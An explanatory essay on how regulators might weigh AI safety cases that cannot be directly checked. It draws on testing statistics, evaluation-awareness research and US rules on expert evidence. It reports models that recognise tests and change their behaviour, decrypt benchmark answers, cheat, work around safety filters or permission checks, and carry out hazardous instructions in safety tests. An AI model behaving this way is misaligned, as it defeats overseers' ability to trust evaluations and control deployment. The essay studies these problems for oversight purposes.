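# How Regulators Should Weigh AI Safety Arguments That Cannot Be Directly Checked

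## What is a safety case, and why can a regulator often not check one?

A safety case sets out, step by step and with evidence, why people should accept a system as safe enough for a particular use. The company that builds the system normally writes the case, a reviewer looks for faults in it, and a decision-maker such as a regulator rules on whether the system may go ahead. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) dates the first formal safety cases to the British nuclear industry in 1965. Railways, aviation and the petrochemical industry use them too.

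AI researchers began working seriously on safety cases in 2024. They apply the idea to frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and expect the developer, the company that trains the model, to make the argument. Anthropic and Google DeepMind both refer to safety cases in their safety policies. Developers also publish risk reports, in which they describe a model's risks and explain their estimates less formally. Both kinds of document are hard for a regulator to check because parts of the argument rest on things the regulator cannot test or, sometimes, see.

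Older safety regulation set design rules and checked whether companies followed them. After accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, critics objected that these rules gave companies little reason to think through the safety of the whole system. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) explains the alternative, which is to require a safety case. The company must show that it has reached an acceptable outcome, by whatever methods suit the system, and the system counts as unsafe until the company makes a convincing argument. Buhl and colleagues think this suits frontier AI because nobody yet knows which rules would work and because developers know far more about their models than regulators do. That same gap in knowledge makes the finished argument hard for a regulator to check. Buhl and colleagues also concede that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases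 work, and that critics say safety cases give false assurance.

### From the top claim to the evidence

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines the usual terms. A claim is a statement that is either true or false. Evidence is a test result, a document or some other item that establishes a fact. An argument is the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claim. A large claim usually breaks down into sub-claims, each with its own evidence.

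Buhl and colleagues sketch a possible safety case for a frontier model. The top claim is that the model does not pose unacceptable risk, which they define for this example as a chance of one in ten million or more per year of causing an event that kills at least 1,000 people. The case applies only within a stated scope, in which anyone with a free account can use the model, a second AI system monitors for misuse, and the developer must write a new case once the model has improved past a certain margin. The sub-claims are that the model stays below several "red lines", which are abilities that would make a catastrophe possible. The developer supports these claims with the views of experts who helped to set the red lines, a report from outside testers, a forecast of how much users could improve the model after release, and evaluations, which are tests of what a model can do or tends to do.

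A reviewer then checks whether the sub-claims, if true, establish the top claim, and whether the evidence supports each sub-claim. In both checks, the reviewer looks for defeaters, which are specific doubts that would invalidate a step of the argument if they turned out to be true. For example, the model may have failed a test of hacking skill only because the testers gave it poor instructions.

The numbers in such claims have precedents. Wasil, Clymer and colleagues (2024), in *Affirmative safety*, suggest that regulators might demand a risk below 1 in 100,000 for certain disasters involving AI-enabled biological weapons, and cite the American requirement that a reactor design keep expected core damage below once in 10,000 years. But a reactor's designers work from a specification and know a good deal about how its parts fail. Lee and colleagues stress that developers discover a model's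 abilities only after training it, and that nobody can yet trace its behaviour to its internal workings as an engineer can trace a fault to a valve. Feakins and colleagues object that the AI safety cases proposed so far rely heavily on testers having found nothing wrong at the end, whereas aircraft are safe to fly because of decisions engineers made throughout development, with test flights as one step among many.

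### Kinds of safety argument

Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, sort the arguments with an analogy. Suppose that the model is a robber and the catastrophe is the theft of a diamond. Why will the robber not steal it? He might be an infant, which is an inability argument: the model lacks the ability to cause the harm. He might be in jail, which is a control argument: safeguards prevent the harm. Or he might simply be someone who does not steal, which is a trustworthiness argument: the model could do the harm but does not tend to. (Clymer and colleagues add a fourth for much more advanced systems, in which trustworthy AI advisers vouch for the model, as the head of a security firm might vouch for the diamond.)

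Inability arguments are the most developed. Testers list the ways the model could help cause a disaster, then design harmless stand-in tasks that it would need to be able to do before it could give that help. They train the model on worked examples to bring out any ability that ordinary prompting misses, and show that it still fails the tasks. Google DeepMind's *Evaluating frontier models for stealth and situational awareness* applied this approach to scheming, which means knowingly and deceptively pursuing goals that conflict with the developer's. A model that fails tests of stealth and of insight into its own situation very likely cannot scheme successfully, and the paper argues that this was true of the Gemini models of the time.

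The argument that a model is too weak to do serious harm stops working as models improve. The safety case then has to depend on safeguards. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) acknowledged that people could use Fable 5 to do serious damage in areas such as cybersecurity if it had no safeguards, so the company diverted queries on some topics to a less capable model. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) uses the same reasoning. Fable and Mythos are one underlying model, and safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology let the company offer Fable to everyone.

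Arguments about tendency are even harder to check, because they concern what a model would do across all the situations it might meet, including ones no tester thought of. Developers already gather evidence about tendency. Anthropic, for example, runs automated audits that look for misbehaviour in simulated situations and reports the results in its system cards, the technical documents that accompany a release.

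### Four reasons why a claim may be uncheckable

Some failures are too rare to test for. A released model receives far more inputs than its testers tried, so a rare input that causes a fatal failure can escape every test and still turn up in use. Clymer and colleagues note that car makers have the same problem, since many more cars go on the road than any manufacturer can stress-test. Car makers partly address this by testing components and building in backups, such as independent brakes. AI developers can similarly have several AI systems check one another, but they must then show that the checkers will not all fail at once.

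A second obstacle is that the model may behave differently when it is being tested. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases in which a model taking a web-search test identified the test and decrypted the answers. A model's ability to recognise that it is being tested is called evaluation awareness. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well twelve models could tell transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model in each commercial family did best.

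That experiment measured what models can do when asked. Whether they act on that knowledge in the middle of a task is a separate question, and the evidence on it is messier. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six models in safety tests and in similar real situations at OpenAI. All six did worse in the tests, whereas the usual fear is that models do better when tested. Telling a model that it was under evaluation made no significant difference. Telling it the purpose of the evaluation did make a difference, and a false description pushed the results the other way. A small experiment by peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, found the more worrying pattern. Telling Fable 5.2 in one added line that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour cut its rate of cheating from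 34% to 7%. The same line barely changed the previous version's rate. The work took a couple of days, and its author calls it very tentative. The two findings may fit together, since the added line also hinted at what the benchmark measured.

Developers' own reports do not settle how much this matters. Anthropic judged the effects on Claude Sonnet 5's behaviour to be modest so far, although the model's internal states appeared largely able to separate tests from real use. In 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, the company found internal signs that the model treated the situation as a test and let this shape a real choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) criticises the company for offering little or no estimate of how the model's behaviour changed as a result. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026)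 cites an outside evaluator who declined to give an alignment assessment of a frontier model because the model's frequent remarks about being in a test made the results unreliable. Counting such remarks is a poor way to measure test awareness, since in the six smaller models the paper examined, they were rare and hardly tracked the internal signal. A regulator cannot mark test results down by a standard amount, because a model may behave better or worse in tests than in real use, and the size of the difference depends on the model and the test.

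Confidentiality is a more ordinary problem. A developer may hold records of real conversations, details of its safeguards or results of dangerous tests, and it may have good reasons, such as users' privacy, not to publish them. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) note that governments and independent researchers need to know how models behave under realistic conditions, but much of the best evidence is private. As that evidence improves, the gap between what developers and outsiders can check grows. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, OpenAI researchers describe a method that uses anonymised conversations with models already in use to simulate the release of a new one. The method addresses some of the weaknesses of artificial tests, but outsiders without such conversations cannot repeat it.

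Finally, a claim may rest on theory or on a forecast. An inability argument has to hold for as long as the model is in use, so the developer must predict what users will get out of the model with better software around it. It must also argue that its testers were about as inventive as the people who will try to misuse the model. No one can confirm either claim on the day of release. Mathematical proof would avoid this problem, but Wasil and colleagues found few formal guarantees of safety for frontier systems.

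### Uncheckable by whom?

When a claim rests on confidential evidence, the developer's staff can check it, but a regulator can do so only if it has the legal power to demand the evidence, a secure place to keep it and people able to interpret it. Other claims, such as those about sufficiently rare failures or what users will build next year, can't be checked by anyone before release, not even the developer.

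A developer can only partly check how closely its tests resemble real use. It has records of how its earlier models behaved in use, which the regulator may not have, but no such records exist for the model awaiting release. An Alignment Forum post, *The safe to dangerous shift is a fundamental problem*, argues that indirect measures have the same problem, because even a probe of the model's internal states needs data from real use to show whether it works.

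A regulator can fix the first kind of ignorance with access, staff and time, but not the second. Even if a developer hands over every file, the regulator may end up only as certain as the developer is. A company may also present something as unknowable when it merely prefers to keep it private.

### A claim of one in a million

Imagine a developer that wants to release a new model and tells the regulator that fewer than one in a million uses will end in severe failure. For a model that handles a million tasks a day, this allows just under one severe failure a day. The developer offers three things in support:

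1. It ran the model on 1,000 test tasks, and none ended in severe failure.
2. It argues that the tests resemble real use, so that the result should carry over.
3. It has internal data which, it says, support the claim, and which it will not publish.

A thousand clean runs are far too few to establish a rate of one in a million, so the safety case has to depend mostly on the other two items. It is hard to show that a test resembles real use. OpenAI, which paused internal use of a long-running model after a series of incidents, holds that an evaluation should match the mix and length of tasks in real deployment. Anthropic classed a Claude Mythos 5.1 result on running influence campaigns as inconclusive, partly because the test used simulated people instead of human targets. Even a close match on the day of release may not last, since people find new uses for a model. The internal data could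 be decisive or worthless, but the regulator has only the developer's word for them and must still make a decision.

Courts have long been in a similar position. A judge who hears a toxicologist or a fingerprint examiner usually cannot repeat the work, and the expert often appears for a party that wants to win, but the court must still reach a decision. American federal judges have screened such testimony since 1993 using a set of factors known as the Daubert criteria, so regulators can learn from decades of experience, including the failures. Clymer and colleagues have already drawn this parallel in AI safety, proposing that outside experts write a "risk case" against each model so that regulators in effect put the model on trial. Feakins and colleagues reply that the British Ministry of Defence considered risk cases and rejected them. The most obvious limit of the comparison is that a court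 decides a single dispute about something that has already happened, whereas a regulator must judge future risk across all the ways people will use the model.

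## Why can testing alone not show that a model is safe?

A thousand clean runs do limit how often a model can fail, but the limit is loose. Suppose that a model fails severely in a fraction p of its runs. Suppose also that the runs are independent, meaning that the outcome of one gives no clue to the outcome of another, and that the test tasks come from the same mix as the tasks of real use. Each run then comes out clean with probability 1 − p, and all n runs come out clean with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result, set that probability to 5%:

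(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) ≈ −p, so p ≈ 3/n. This is the 95% upper bound on the failure rate. If the true rate were higher than 3/n, n runs would produce at least one failure more than 95% of the time.

The developer in the example ran 1,000 clean tests, so its upper bound on the rate of severe failures is 0.3%. At a million tasks a day, that rate would mean 3,000 severe failures a day, whereas the developer claims fewer than one. To support the claim by testing alone, the developer would need about three million clean runs. If one run failed, the developer would need about 4.7 million runs in total.

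Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that monitoring of internal use found the model working around safety filters or broken permission checks in fewer than 0.01% of monitored outputs. These failures were not severe, and Anthropic judged that the model was trying to finish the user's task. But a test of 1,000 runs has at least a 90% chance of missing behaviour that rare.

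### An older problem in aircraft software

Engineers of safety-critical software have faced the same limit. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers a system that must have no more than a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. Such a system would run for about ten billion hours, on average, before it failed. Testing one copy until it failed would take over a million years, and testing 10,000 copies at once would still take 114 years.

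Having several programs check one another does not solve the problem, because their failures may not be independent. If three separately written versions each fail once in a million executions, and their failures are independent, two of them will fail on the same execution only about three times in a trillion. But Butler and Finelli cite an experiment by Knight and Leveson, who ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs and found far more joint failures than independence would predict. Engineers also cannot establish independence by testing at the failure rates that matter. In one of Butler and Finelli's examples, joint failures happen a thousand times more often than independence implies, yet a test lasting 100 years would most likely show none. AI systems that check one another have the same problem, particularly if the developer trained them on similar data. Butler and Finelli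 reluctantly concluded that engineers must either accept a lower reliability requirement or give up on proving reliability by experiment.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993) reached a similar conclusion in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* using Bayesian statistics, which combine the evidence with the observer's prior beliefs. An observer with no prior knowledge who sees a system run for 1,000 hours without a failure should give only even odds that it will run for another 1,000 without one. In the AI example, that means an even chance of a severe failure within the next 1,000 tasks, which the model would complete in about a minute and a half.

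To conclude more than this, the observer needs good reasons for confidence before the test begins, and Littlewood and Strigini found the usual reasons too weak. For example, if a development method has succeeded in all of n earlier projects, an observer who knows nothing else should put its chance of succeeding next time at (n + 1)/(n + 2), which is 86% after five successes. A repair can also introduce a new fault, and only another long run without failures would show that it had not. A developer that retrains a model after a failed test should therefore expect to start a new run from zero. Combining several kinds of evidence increases confidence, but not by the several orders of magnitude that some requirements demand.

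Computers have become much faster since then, and Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, accepted that very large simulated tests had become feasible. The doubt is then whether the test set-up and the procedure that judges the outputs can be trusted. They also denied having set a fixed numerical limit on what testing can show, because the limit depends on the system and the available evidence. For AI software that can run in parallel, three million runs is a large but not absurd number, so a regulator should worry at least as much about the two assumptions behind the formula.

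### When the assumptions fail

Test runs are often far from independent. Willison (2025) quotes Anthropic's account of tests that gave Claude Haiku 4.5 chances to commit blackmail or attempt murder. The tests were many similar variants of three core scenarios. If every variant of a scenario came out the same way, 1,000 runs would provide no more evidence than three, and the upper bound on the failure rate after three clean runs is 63%. Most test sets are probably better than that, but the number of runs alone does not show how much better.

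The test tasks may also differ from real use. If testers never tried the kinds of tasks that make up 1% of real use, no number of clean runs on the other 99% can bring the upper bound on the failure rate below 1%. Littlewood and Strigini pointed out in 1993 that a product's reliability depends on where it is used, and that the same operating system can be much more reliable at one site than at another. An AI model's surroundings change whenever users connect it to new tools.

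A further weakness of ability tests is that a model may fail a task it is able to do. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that when outside firms tested Claude Fable 5, the safeguards sent about 8% of the tasks in one firm's index to an older model, and another firm got refusals on nearly all biology and cybersecurity questions. These scores measure the product with its safeguards on, so using them to argue that the model lacks dangerous abilities would be a serious mistake.

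Running more tests of the same kind does not always help. If two explanations predict exactly the same observations, no quantity of such observations can show which is true. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee, 2026) makes this mathematical point about AI systems that judge people, such as job applicants, but it applies generally. A model that always behaves well and a model that behaves well only when it recognises a test will both pass every test they recognise, so no number of such passes can show which kind of model is being tested.

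### How often do models recognise a test?

Estimates of how well models can tell a test from real use depend heavily on how researchers measure this ability. Some ask the model directly, as Li and colleagues did. In a 2025 experiment by Needham and colleagues, which Li and colleagues cite, the top score among nine models was 0.83 overall, where 1 is perfect, and 0.95 for tasks in which a model acts through tools.

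Other studies count how often a model mentions being tested in its written reasoning. Li and colleagues report 2025 figures showing that Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoned about evaluations in up to a third of its runs in tests of scheming, and that the rate for Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 20% to 80% during training. In *SayDo* (2026), models given hazardous robot tasks expressed suspicion of a test in 19% of episodes where they answered once and 6% where they controlled the robot step by step, though most of these cases came from one model. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) found hardly any such remarks, but describes its count as only a lower bound.

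Researchers can also look for signs in a model's internal activity that it is aware of being tested. *Evaluation Awareness*, a set of notes on Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, says the company found such signs in about 29% of transcripts from its main behavioural tests. *Claude Knew It Was Being Tested 26% of the Time*, a Robo Rhythms blog post on Anthropic's research, gives the 26% figure for a standard set of programming problems. The 43% that Anthropic reported for Mythos 5.2 is a stricter measure, because it counts only cases in which the belief that it was being tested also affected a real choice.

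A model may act more safely when it suspects a test, so test results may understate the danger. Anthropic withheld the full results of the Haiku 4.5 tests because it did not trust them to represent the model's behaviour in real situations like those tested. In *SayDo*, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the episodes where it suspected a test and in 39% of the others. Recognising a test does not always change what a model does, however. In one episode, a model wrote that it was probably in a simulated test and that refusing might be the correct answer, then carried out the hazardous instruction anyway.

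Reviewers may be unable to identify which runs were affected by test awareness, because what models write may be an unreliable guide, as *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) also warns. Discarding 43% of 1,000 clean runs would leave 570 and raise the upper bound only from 0.3% to about 0.5%, but the discarded runs would not be a random selection. In the Mythos Preview tests, clear written signs of awareness appeared mainly in the most extreme scenarios and in those designed to look like tests, so discarding those runs would remove much of the evidence about the worst outcomes.

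Real use provides evidence that tests cannot, and regulators don't have that evidence before a model is released. In 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates frontier models, reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. It agreed that the risk of catastrophe was very low but not negligible, and said it would have been less confident if the public had not already used the model for weeks without a major incident.

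### Which assumptions can anyone test?

A regulator could at least require the developer to write down the assumptions behind its evaluations. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, propose that developers publish and justify each of these assumptions, and that outside experts review the justifications. The paper lists ten assumptions, three about existing models and seven about future ones. Several concern "precursor" abilities, which are supposed to appear before the dangerous ones and give warning.

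The table merges two pairs that raise the same issue for existing and future models. The middle column gives Barnett and Thiergart's view of whether a developer can justify each assumption. The last column shows whether anyone can test it, which is a narrower question.

| Assumption | Can a developer justify it? | Can anyone test it before release? |
|---|---|---|
| Testers have considered every relevant threat from the existing model | Perhaps for misuse by people; much harder for a model acting on its own | No. A search can find a missing threat but cannot show that none is missing |
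| A model that fails the stand-in tasks would fail the dangerous task too | Perhaps for misuse; unclear for a model acting on its own | Partly, using harmless versions of the dangerous task |
| Testers have brought out the model's full ability | Perhaps for misuse, if testers have more access than users; unclear for a model acting on its own | Partly. A second team can try to get more out of the model |
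| Testers have considered every relevant threat from the next models | Not yet for misuse; not feasible for models acting on their own | No |
| Precursor abilities always appear first | Not at present | Only on past models |
| The gap between precursor and danger is long enough to react | No | Only on past models |
| The developer tracks everything that makes its models more capable | Perhaps, if it must report honestly | Largely, through an audit |
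| Forecasts of ability are accurate | Not without a track record | Only by checking earlier forecasts against what happened |

In the running example, the developer makes one broad claim that its tests resemble real use. With a list like this, the developer would have to divide that claim into parts, some of which it could then test.

Barnett and Thiergart also want development of high-risk systems to stop unless reviewers judge that the assumptions hold with very high probability. They say developers cannot yet justify several of these assumptions, so the rule would halt any high-risk project whose safety case rests on these evaluations. Whether that is reasonable depends on how likely one thinks a catastrophe is and how much harm one thinks a delay would do. A regulator that rejects this rule can still require developers to list their assumptions.

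### Questions that science can ask but not answer

Better methods may settle some of the untestable assumptions, but perhaps not all. In *Science and Trans-Science* (1972), the physicist Alvin Weinberg proposed the term "trans-scientific" for questions of fact that can be asked of science but not answered by it. One of his examples was whether a very small dose of radiation raises the mutation rate in mice by half a percent, as results at high doses suggest. A direct experiment at the 95% confidence level would need about eight billion mice. Another example was the chance of a catastrophic reactor accident, which engineers might estimate at one in ten million per reactor per year. To check that estimate directly, they would have to run about 1,000 reactors for 10,000 years.

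Besides questions that would cost too much to answer, Weinberg called questions trans-scientific when they concern the behaviour of particular people, which varies too much to predict, or when they depend on values. A letter in *Minerva*, also titled *Science and Trans-Science*, objected that he had mixed questions science can never answer with questions it cannot answer yet. A regulator needs this distinction because waiting for better methods makes sense only for the second kind.

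The claim of one severe failure in a million tasks can in principle be tested, so it is not trans-scientific, if the developer can specify the tasks and judge the results. The top claim in Buhl and colleagues' example, that the yearly chance of a mass-casualty event is below one in ten million, is much closer to Weinberg's reactor example. Direct evidence for it would take about 30 million years of use without such an event. Whether a particular group will find a way to misuse the model next year depends on individual behaviour. How much risk the public should accept is a question of values that better tests will not answer.

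Scientists do not yet seem able to tell whether a model behaves well only because it recognises tests. But the question concerns a model that already exists, and a new kind of evidence might settle it. Li and colleagues cite experiments in which researchers detected test awareness in a model's internal activity and changed its safety-relevant behaviour by altering that activity. Such interpretability methods still need checking against real use, but a developer claims too much if it calls the question unanswerable in principle.

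Formal proof can help with narrower claims, such as that the software around a model never lets it write to a protected file. But Littlewood and Strigini noted that a proof applies to a formal description of a system and its environment, which may not match the real ones. To prove that a model will never cause severe harm, someone would first have to formally define severe harm and every situation in which the model might cause it.

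Engineers can sometimes make a question that tests cannot settle matter less. Weinberg described how reactor designers cut radioactive emissions to a hundredth or less of the original limit, which made the dispute about low doses of radiation much less important. An AI developer could restrict who uses a model and what it can do until the safety case rests only on claims that tests can support.

For the questions that remain, Weinberg favoured formal hearings with cross-examination of opposing experts. He thought hearings were a poor way to settle a scientific question but a good way to make experts admit the limits of their knowledge. He wrote that neither side in the dispute over low-level radiation had been quite willing to say that the question could not be resolved.

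## What rules do courts use to screen expert claims?

Weinberg's hearings resemble an American trial, where lawyers cross-examine each side's experts, except that at a trial the judge must first allow the expert to testify. The judge decides whether the jury may consider a piece of evidence (its admissibility), and the jurors then decide how much it counts towards their conclusion (its weight). For most of the twentieth century, judges assessed a new scientific method largely by what other scientists thought of it.

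### From general acceptance to reliability

In *Frye v. United States* (1923), an appeals court held that a scientific method must have "gained general acceptance in the particular field in which it belongs" before an expert can testify about its results. James Frye, on trial for murder in Washington, wanted an expert to tell the jury that he had passed an early lie-detector test, which was based on the theory that lying raises systolic blood pressure. The trial judge excluded the testimony. The appeals court agreed in a short opinion that cited no earlier cases, finding that the test had not yet gained general acceptance among physiologists and psychologists.

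Under the Frye test, a judge only has to find out whether the relevant experts generally accept a method. But the test excludes sound methods that are too new to be widely accepted, and it admits bad ones if a whole field believes in them. New York, Illinois and several other states still use versions of it.

Federal courts gave up the *Frye* test because of a lawsuit over Bendectin, a morning-sickness drug that about 17.5 million pregnant women in the United States took between 1957 and 1982. The families of Jason Daubert and Eric Schuller, two boys with serious birth defects, sued the manufacturer, Merrell Dow. The company's expert had reviewed more than 30 published studies covering over 130,000 patients, none of which had found that the drug caused birth defects in humans. The families' eight experts thought that it could, based on test-tube and animal studies, the drug's structural similarity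 to chemicals known to cause birth defects, and a reanalysis of the published human studies. The lower courts ruled for the company. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, applied the *Frye* test and rejected the reanalysis because it had not been published or peer reviewed.

In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the Supreme Court unanimously held that *Frye* no longer governed federal trials. Congress had enacted the Federal Rules of Evidence in 1975, and Rule 702, on expert testimony, did not mention general acceptance. Seven of the nine justices also held that the judge must make sure that expert testimony is both reliable and relevant to the dispute. Justice Harry Blackmun, who wrote the opinion, called this kind of relevance "fit". For example, knowledge of the phases of the moon can help a jury decide whether a certain night was dark, but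 not whether someone was likely to behave irrationally that night, unless science has established a link between the moon's phases and irrational behavior.

Blackmun then listed the considerations now known as the Daubert criteria:

1. Can anyone test the theory or technique, and has anyone done so? The Court took this from the philosopher Karl Popper, who held that a scientific claim must be open to refutation.
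2. Have other scientists reviewed it, and has a journal published it? Reviewers may catch errors, but Blackmun accepted that some sound work is too new or too specialised to have been published.
3. What is its known or potential error rate? His example was a technique for identifying speakers from recordings of their voices, whose error rate researchers had studied.
4. Are there standards that control how practitioners use it, and do they keep to them?
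5. Do experts in the field generally accept it? The old test survives here as one consideration, and a judge may be sceptical of a well-known method that has few supporters.

Blackmun described the inquiry as "a flexible one". An expert can fail one criterion and still testify, and a judge may consider other factors. Chief Justice William Rehnquist, joined by one other justice, agreed that *Frye* no longer applied but objected to making judges into "amateur scientists". He said he did not know what it meant for a theory's scientific status to depend on its falsifiability, and suspected that some other judges wouldn't either.

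### Research done for the lawsuit

The Supreme Court did not decide whether the families' experts met the new test. It returned the case to the Ninth Circuit, which ruled against the families again in 1995. Judge Alex Kozinski's opinion considered whether the experts had done their research independently of the lawsuit or had formed their opinions in order to testify, a factor Blackmun had not listed. Research that began before the lawsuit is less likely to be biased towards the side that hired the expert.

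Work done for a lawsuit could still be admissible, but the party offering it needed other objective evidence that it was sound. The best evidence was publication after peer review. Without it, the experts had to explain exactly how they had reached their conclusions and cite an outside source, such as a journal article or a professional body's policy statement, showing that at least a recognised minority of scientists used the same method. None of the families' experts had published their Bendectin work in a scientific journal, despite years of litigation over the drug. Kozinski ruled that the qualifications, conclusions and assurances of reliability they offered were not enough.

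Like research done for a lawsuit, a developer's safety case is written for the body that will judge it. But Kozinski made an exception for fields such as fingerprint analysis, whose practitioners work mainly for the courts, and said that the purpose of the research should count for little there. By that reasoning, a regulator should not reject a safety case merely because the developer wrote it for the regulator. The ruling's demand for outside support seems more useful than the question of why the research was done.

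The experts' testimony also had a problem of fit. Under California law, the families had to show that Bendectin had more likely than not caused the boys' defects. If a defect occurs in 1 in 1,000 births without a drug and 1.5 in 1,000 with it, two of every three affected children whose mothers took the drug would have had the defect anyway, so the drug probably did not cause any given child's defect. In general, a drug that multiplies the risk by R accounts for a share of 1 − 1/R of the cases among those exposed, which exceeds one half only when R is greater than 2. None of the families' epidemiologists claimed that Bendectin more than doubled the risk. Kozinski accepted that a smaller increase could be enough if other evidence ruled out the competing causes for a particular child. But evidence that the drug might raise the risk somewhat could not alone meet the "more likely than not" standard,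 even if the science was sound.

### The analytical gap

In *Daubert*, the Supreme Court had told judges to look at an expert's methods and leave the conclusions alone, which proved hard to do. Robert Joiner, an electrician in Georgia, had worked for years with transformer fluid that was sometimes contaminated with industrial chemicals called PCBs. He developed lung cancer and sued General Electric and other companies. He had been a smoker, but his experts thought PCBs had promoted the cancer. They cited experiments in which infant mice developed tumours after researchers injected them with massive doses of PCBs. Joiner was an adult with far lower exposure and a different kind of cancer. The experts also cited four studies of workers. In one, the researchers had declined to blame PCBs for the deaths they found, and another did not mention PCBs.

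In *General Electric v. Joiner* (1997), the Supreme Court upheld the trial judge's decision to exclude the experts. It held that methods and conclusions "are not entirely distinct from one another", and that a judge need not admit an opinion connected to the data only by the expert's say-so. A judge may find "too great an analytical gap" between the data and the opinion. The experts had cited real studies, and animal experiments are a respectable method, but neither was enough to support their conclusions about Joiner's cancer. A developer that claims a failure rate below one in a million after running 1,000 tests without a failure leaves the same kind of gap.

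*Joiner* also held that appeals courts may overturn these rulings only for "abuse of discretion", meaning that the trial judge's decision was unreasonable or rested on a legal mistake. Two trial judges can therefore rule in opposite ways on much the same evidence and both be upheld.

*Kumho Tire v. Carmichael* (1999) extended the judge's duty to screen testimony to experts who are not scientists. A tyre on Carmichael's minivan had blown out, killing one passenger and injuring others. His expert, a tyre-failure analyst, examined the tyre by sight and touch and blamed a defect. He assumed that a defect had caused the failure unless the tyre showed at least two of four signs of misuse. But this tyre was bald in places, had two badly repaired punctures, and showed some of the signs, which he explained away. He couldn't say whether it had run for 10,000 miles or 50,000.

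The Court accepted that an experienced person can learn a lot by inspecting a tyre, but the trial judge had to decide whether the expert's method could support the conclusion about the tyre in question. Nothing showed that other experts used the two-sign rule. Experts must be as rigorous in court as they are in their ordinary work. Judges may apply the Daubert criteria to any kind of expert when those criteria are useful, and may use other considerations when they are not. The Court also noted that general acceptance within a discipline does not show that a claim is reliable if the whole discipline is unreliable, as with astrology.

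### A ruling step by step

Suppose a factory worker sues her employer, claiming that a solvent gave her kidney disease, and wants a toxicologist to testify. Before the trial, the toxicologist must normally give the other side a written report of her opinions, the reasons for them, the data she considered and what she is being paid. If some of the data are trade secrets, the judge can restrict who sees them, but the employer's lawyers and experts will normally get to examine them. An expert who relied on data that only her own side could see would risk having her testimony excluded.

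The employer's lawyers then question the toxicologist under oath and ask the judge to exclude her. The burden of proof is on the worker, because she is the one offering the testimony. She must show that the toxicologist is qualified, and that it is more likely than not that:

- the testimony will help the jury;
- the toxicologist had sufficient facts or data;
- her principles and methods are reliable;
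- her opinion reflects a reliable application of those methods to this case.

The judge may hold a hearing and may consider material that the jury will never see. But the judge does not decide the disputed question itself, such as whether a solvent caused a disease. Rule 702 was amended in 2000 to incorporate *Daubert* and the cases that followed it. The official notes to that amendment explain that the party offering an expert must show that the opinion is reliable, but need not show that it is correct. A judge can therefore admit testimony from two experts who contradict each other.

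The judge can also admit only part of the testimony. The toxicologist might be allowed to tell the jury that the solvent can damage kidneys, but not that it damaged this worker's. If the worker has no other evidence of cause, the judge can end the case without a trial, as happened to the Bendectin families. If the judge admits the testimony, the employer can cross-examine the toxicologist and call its own experts, and the jury may believe all, some or none of what it hears.

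Many judges skipped part of this work. Some appeals courts had told them to exclude an expert only when the opinion was "so fundamentally unsupported" that it could not help the jury, and to leave other doubts about the expert's data to the jurors. In December 2023, an amendment to Rule 702 put the burden of proof and the "more likely than not" standard into the text. Judge Jesse Furman, who chairs the committee that drafts changes to the federal evidence rules, explains in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (2026) that many courts and litigants had been treating the rule's requirements as questions of weight for the jury. The amendment also reworded the last requirement to have the judge check whether the opinion stays within what the method can support.

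The Supreme Court had already applied the standard to questions of admissibility in 1987. The amendment also left many questions to the jury. The notes give the example of an expert who has a sufficient basis for an opinion but has not read every study on the subject, an omission that affects only the weight of the testimony. In May 2026 the committee voted unanimously to seek comment on adding the same standard to the general rule on admissibility.

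### When the witness is a machine

Rule 702 covers an expert's reliance on an AI system. It does not clearly apply when a party offers the system's output through a witness who has no idea how the system works. Furman's example is a witness who merely "pressed the button" on a facial recognition system. Earlier in the committee's work, Judge Richard Sullivan worried about systems that no witness could explain. Law360's *Judiciary Advisers Back Development Of AI Evidence Rules* reports that he said such a system might still be reliable but could not go through "the traditional Daubert analysis".

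The committee responded with a proposed Rule 707, which it published for comment in August 2025. If a party offered "machine-generated" evidence without an expert, the evidence would have to meet the requirements of Rule 702 whenever the same conclusion from a human would count as expert testimony. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' *Meeting Agenda* (2026) covers the two hearings and more than 70 written comments that followed.

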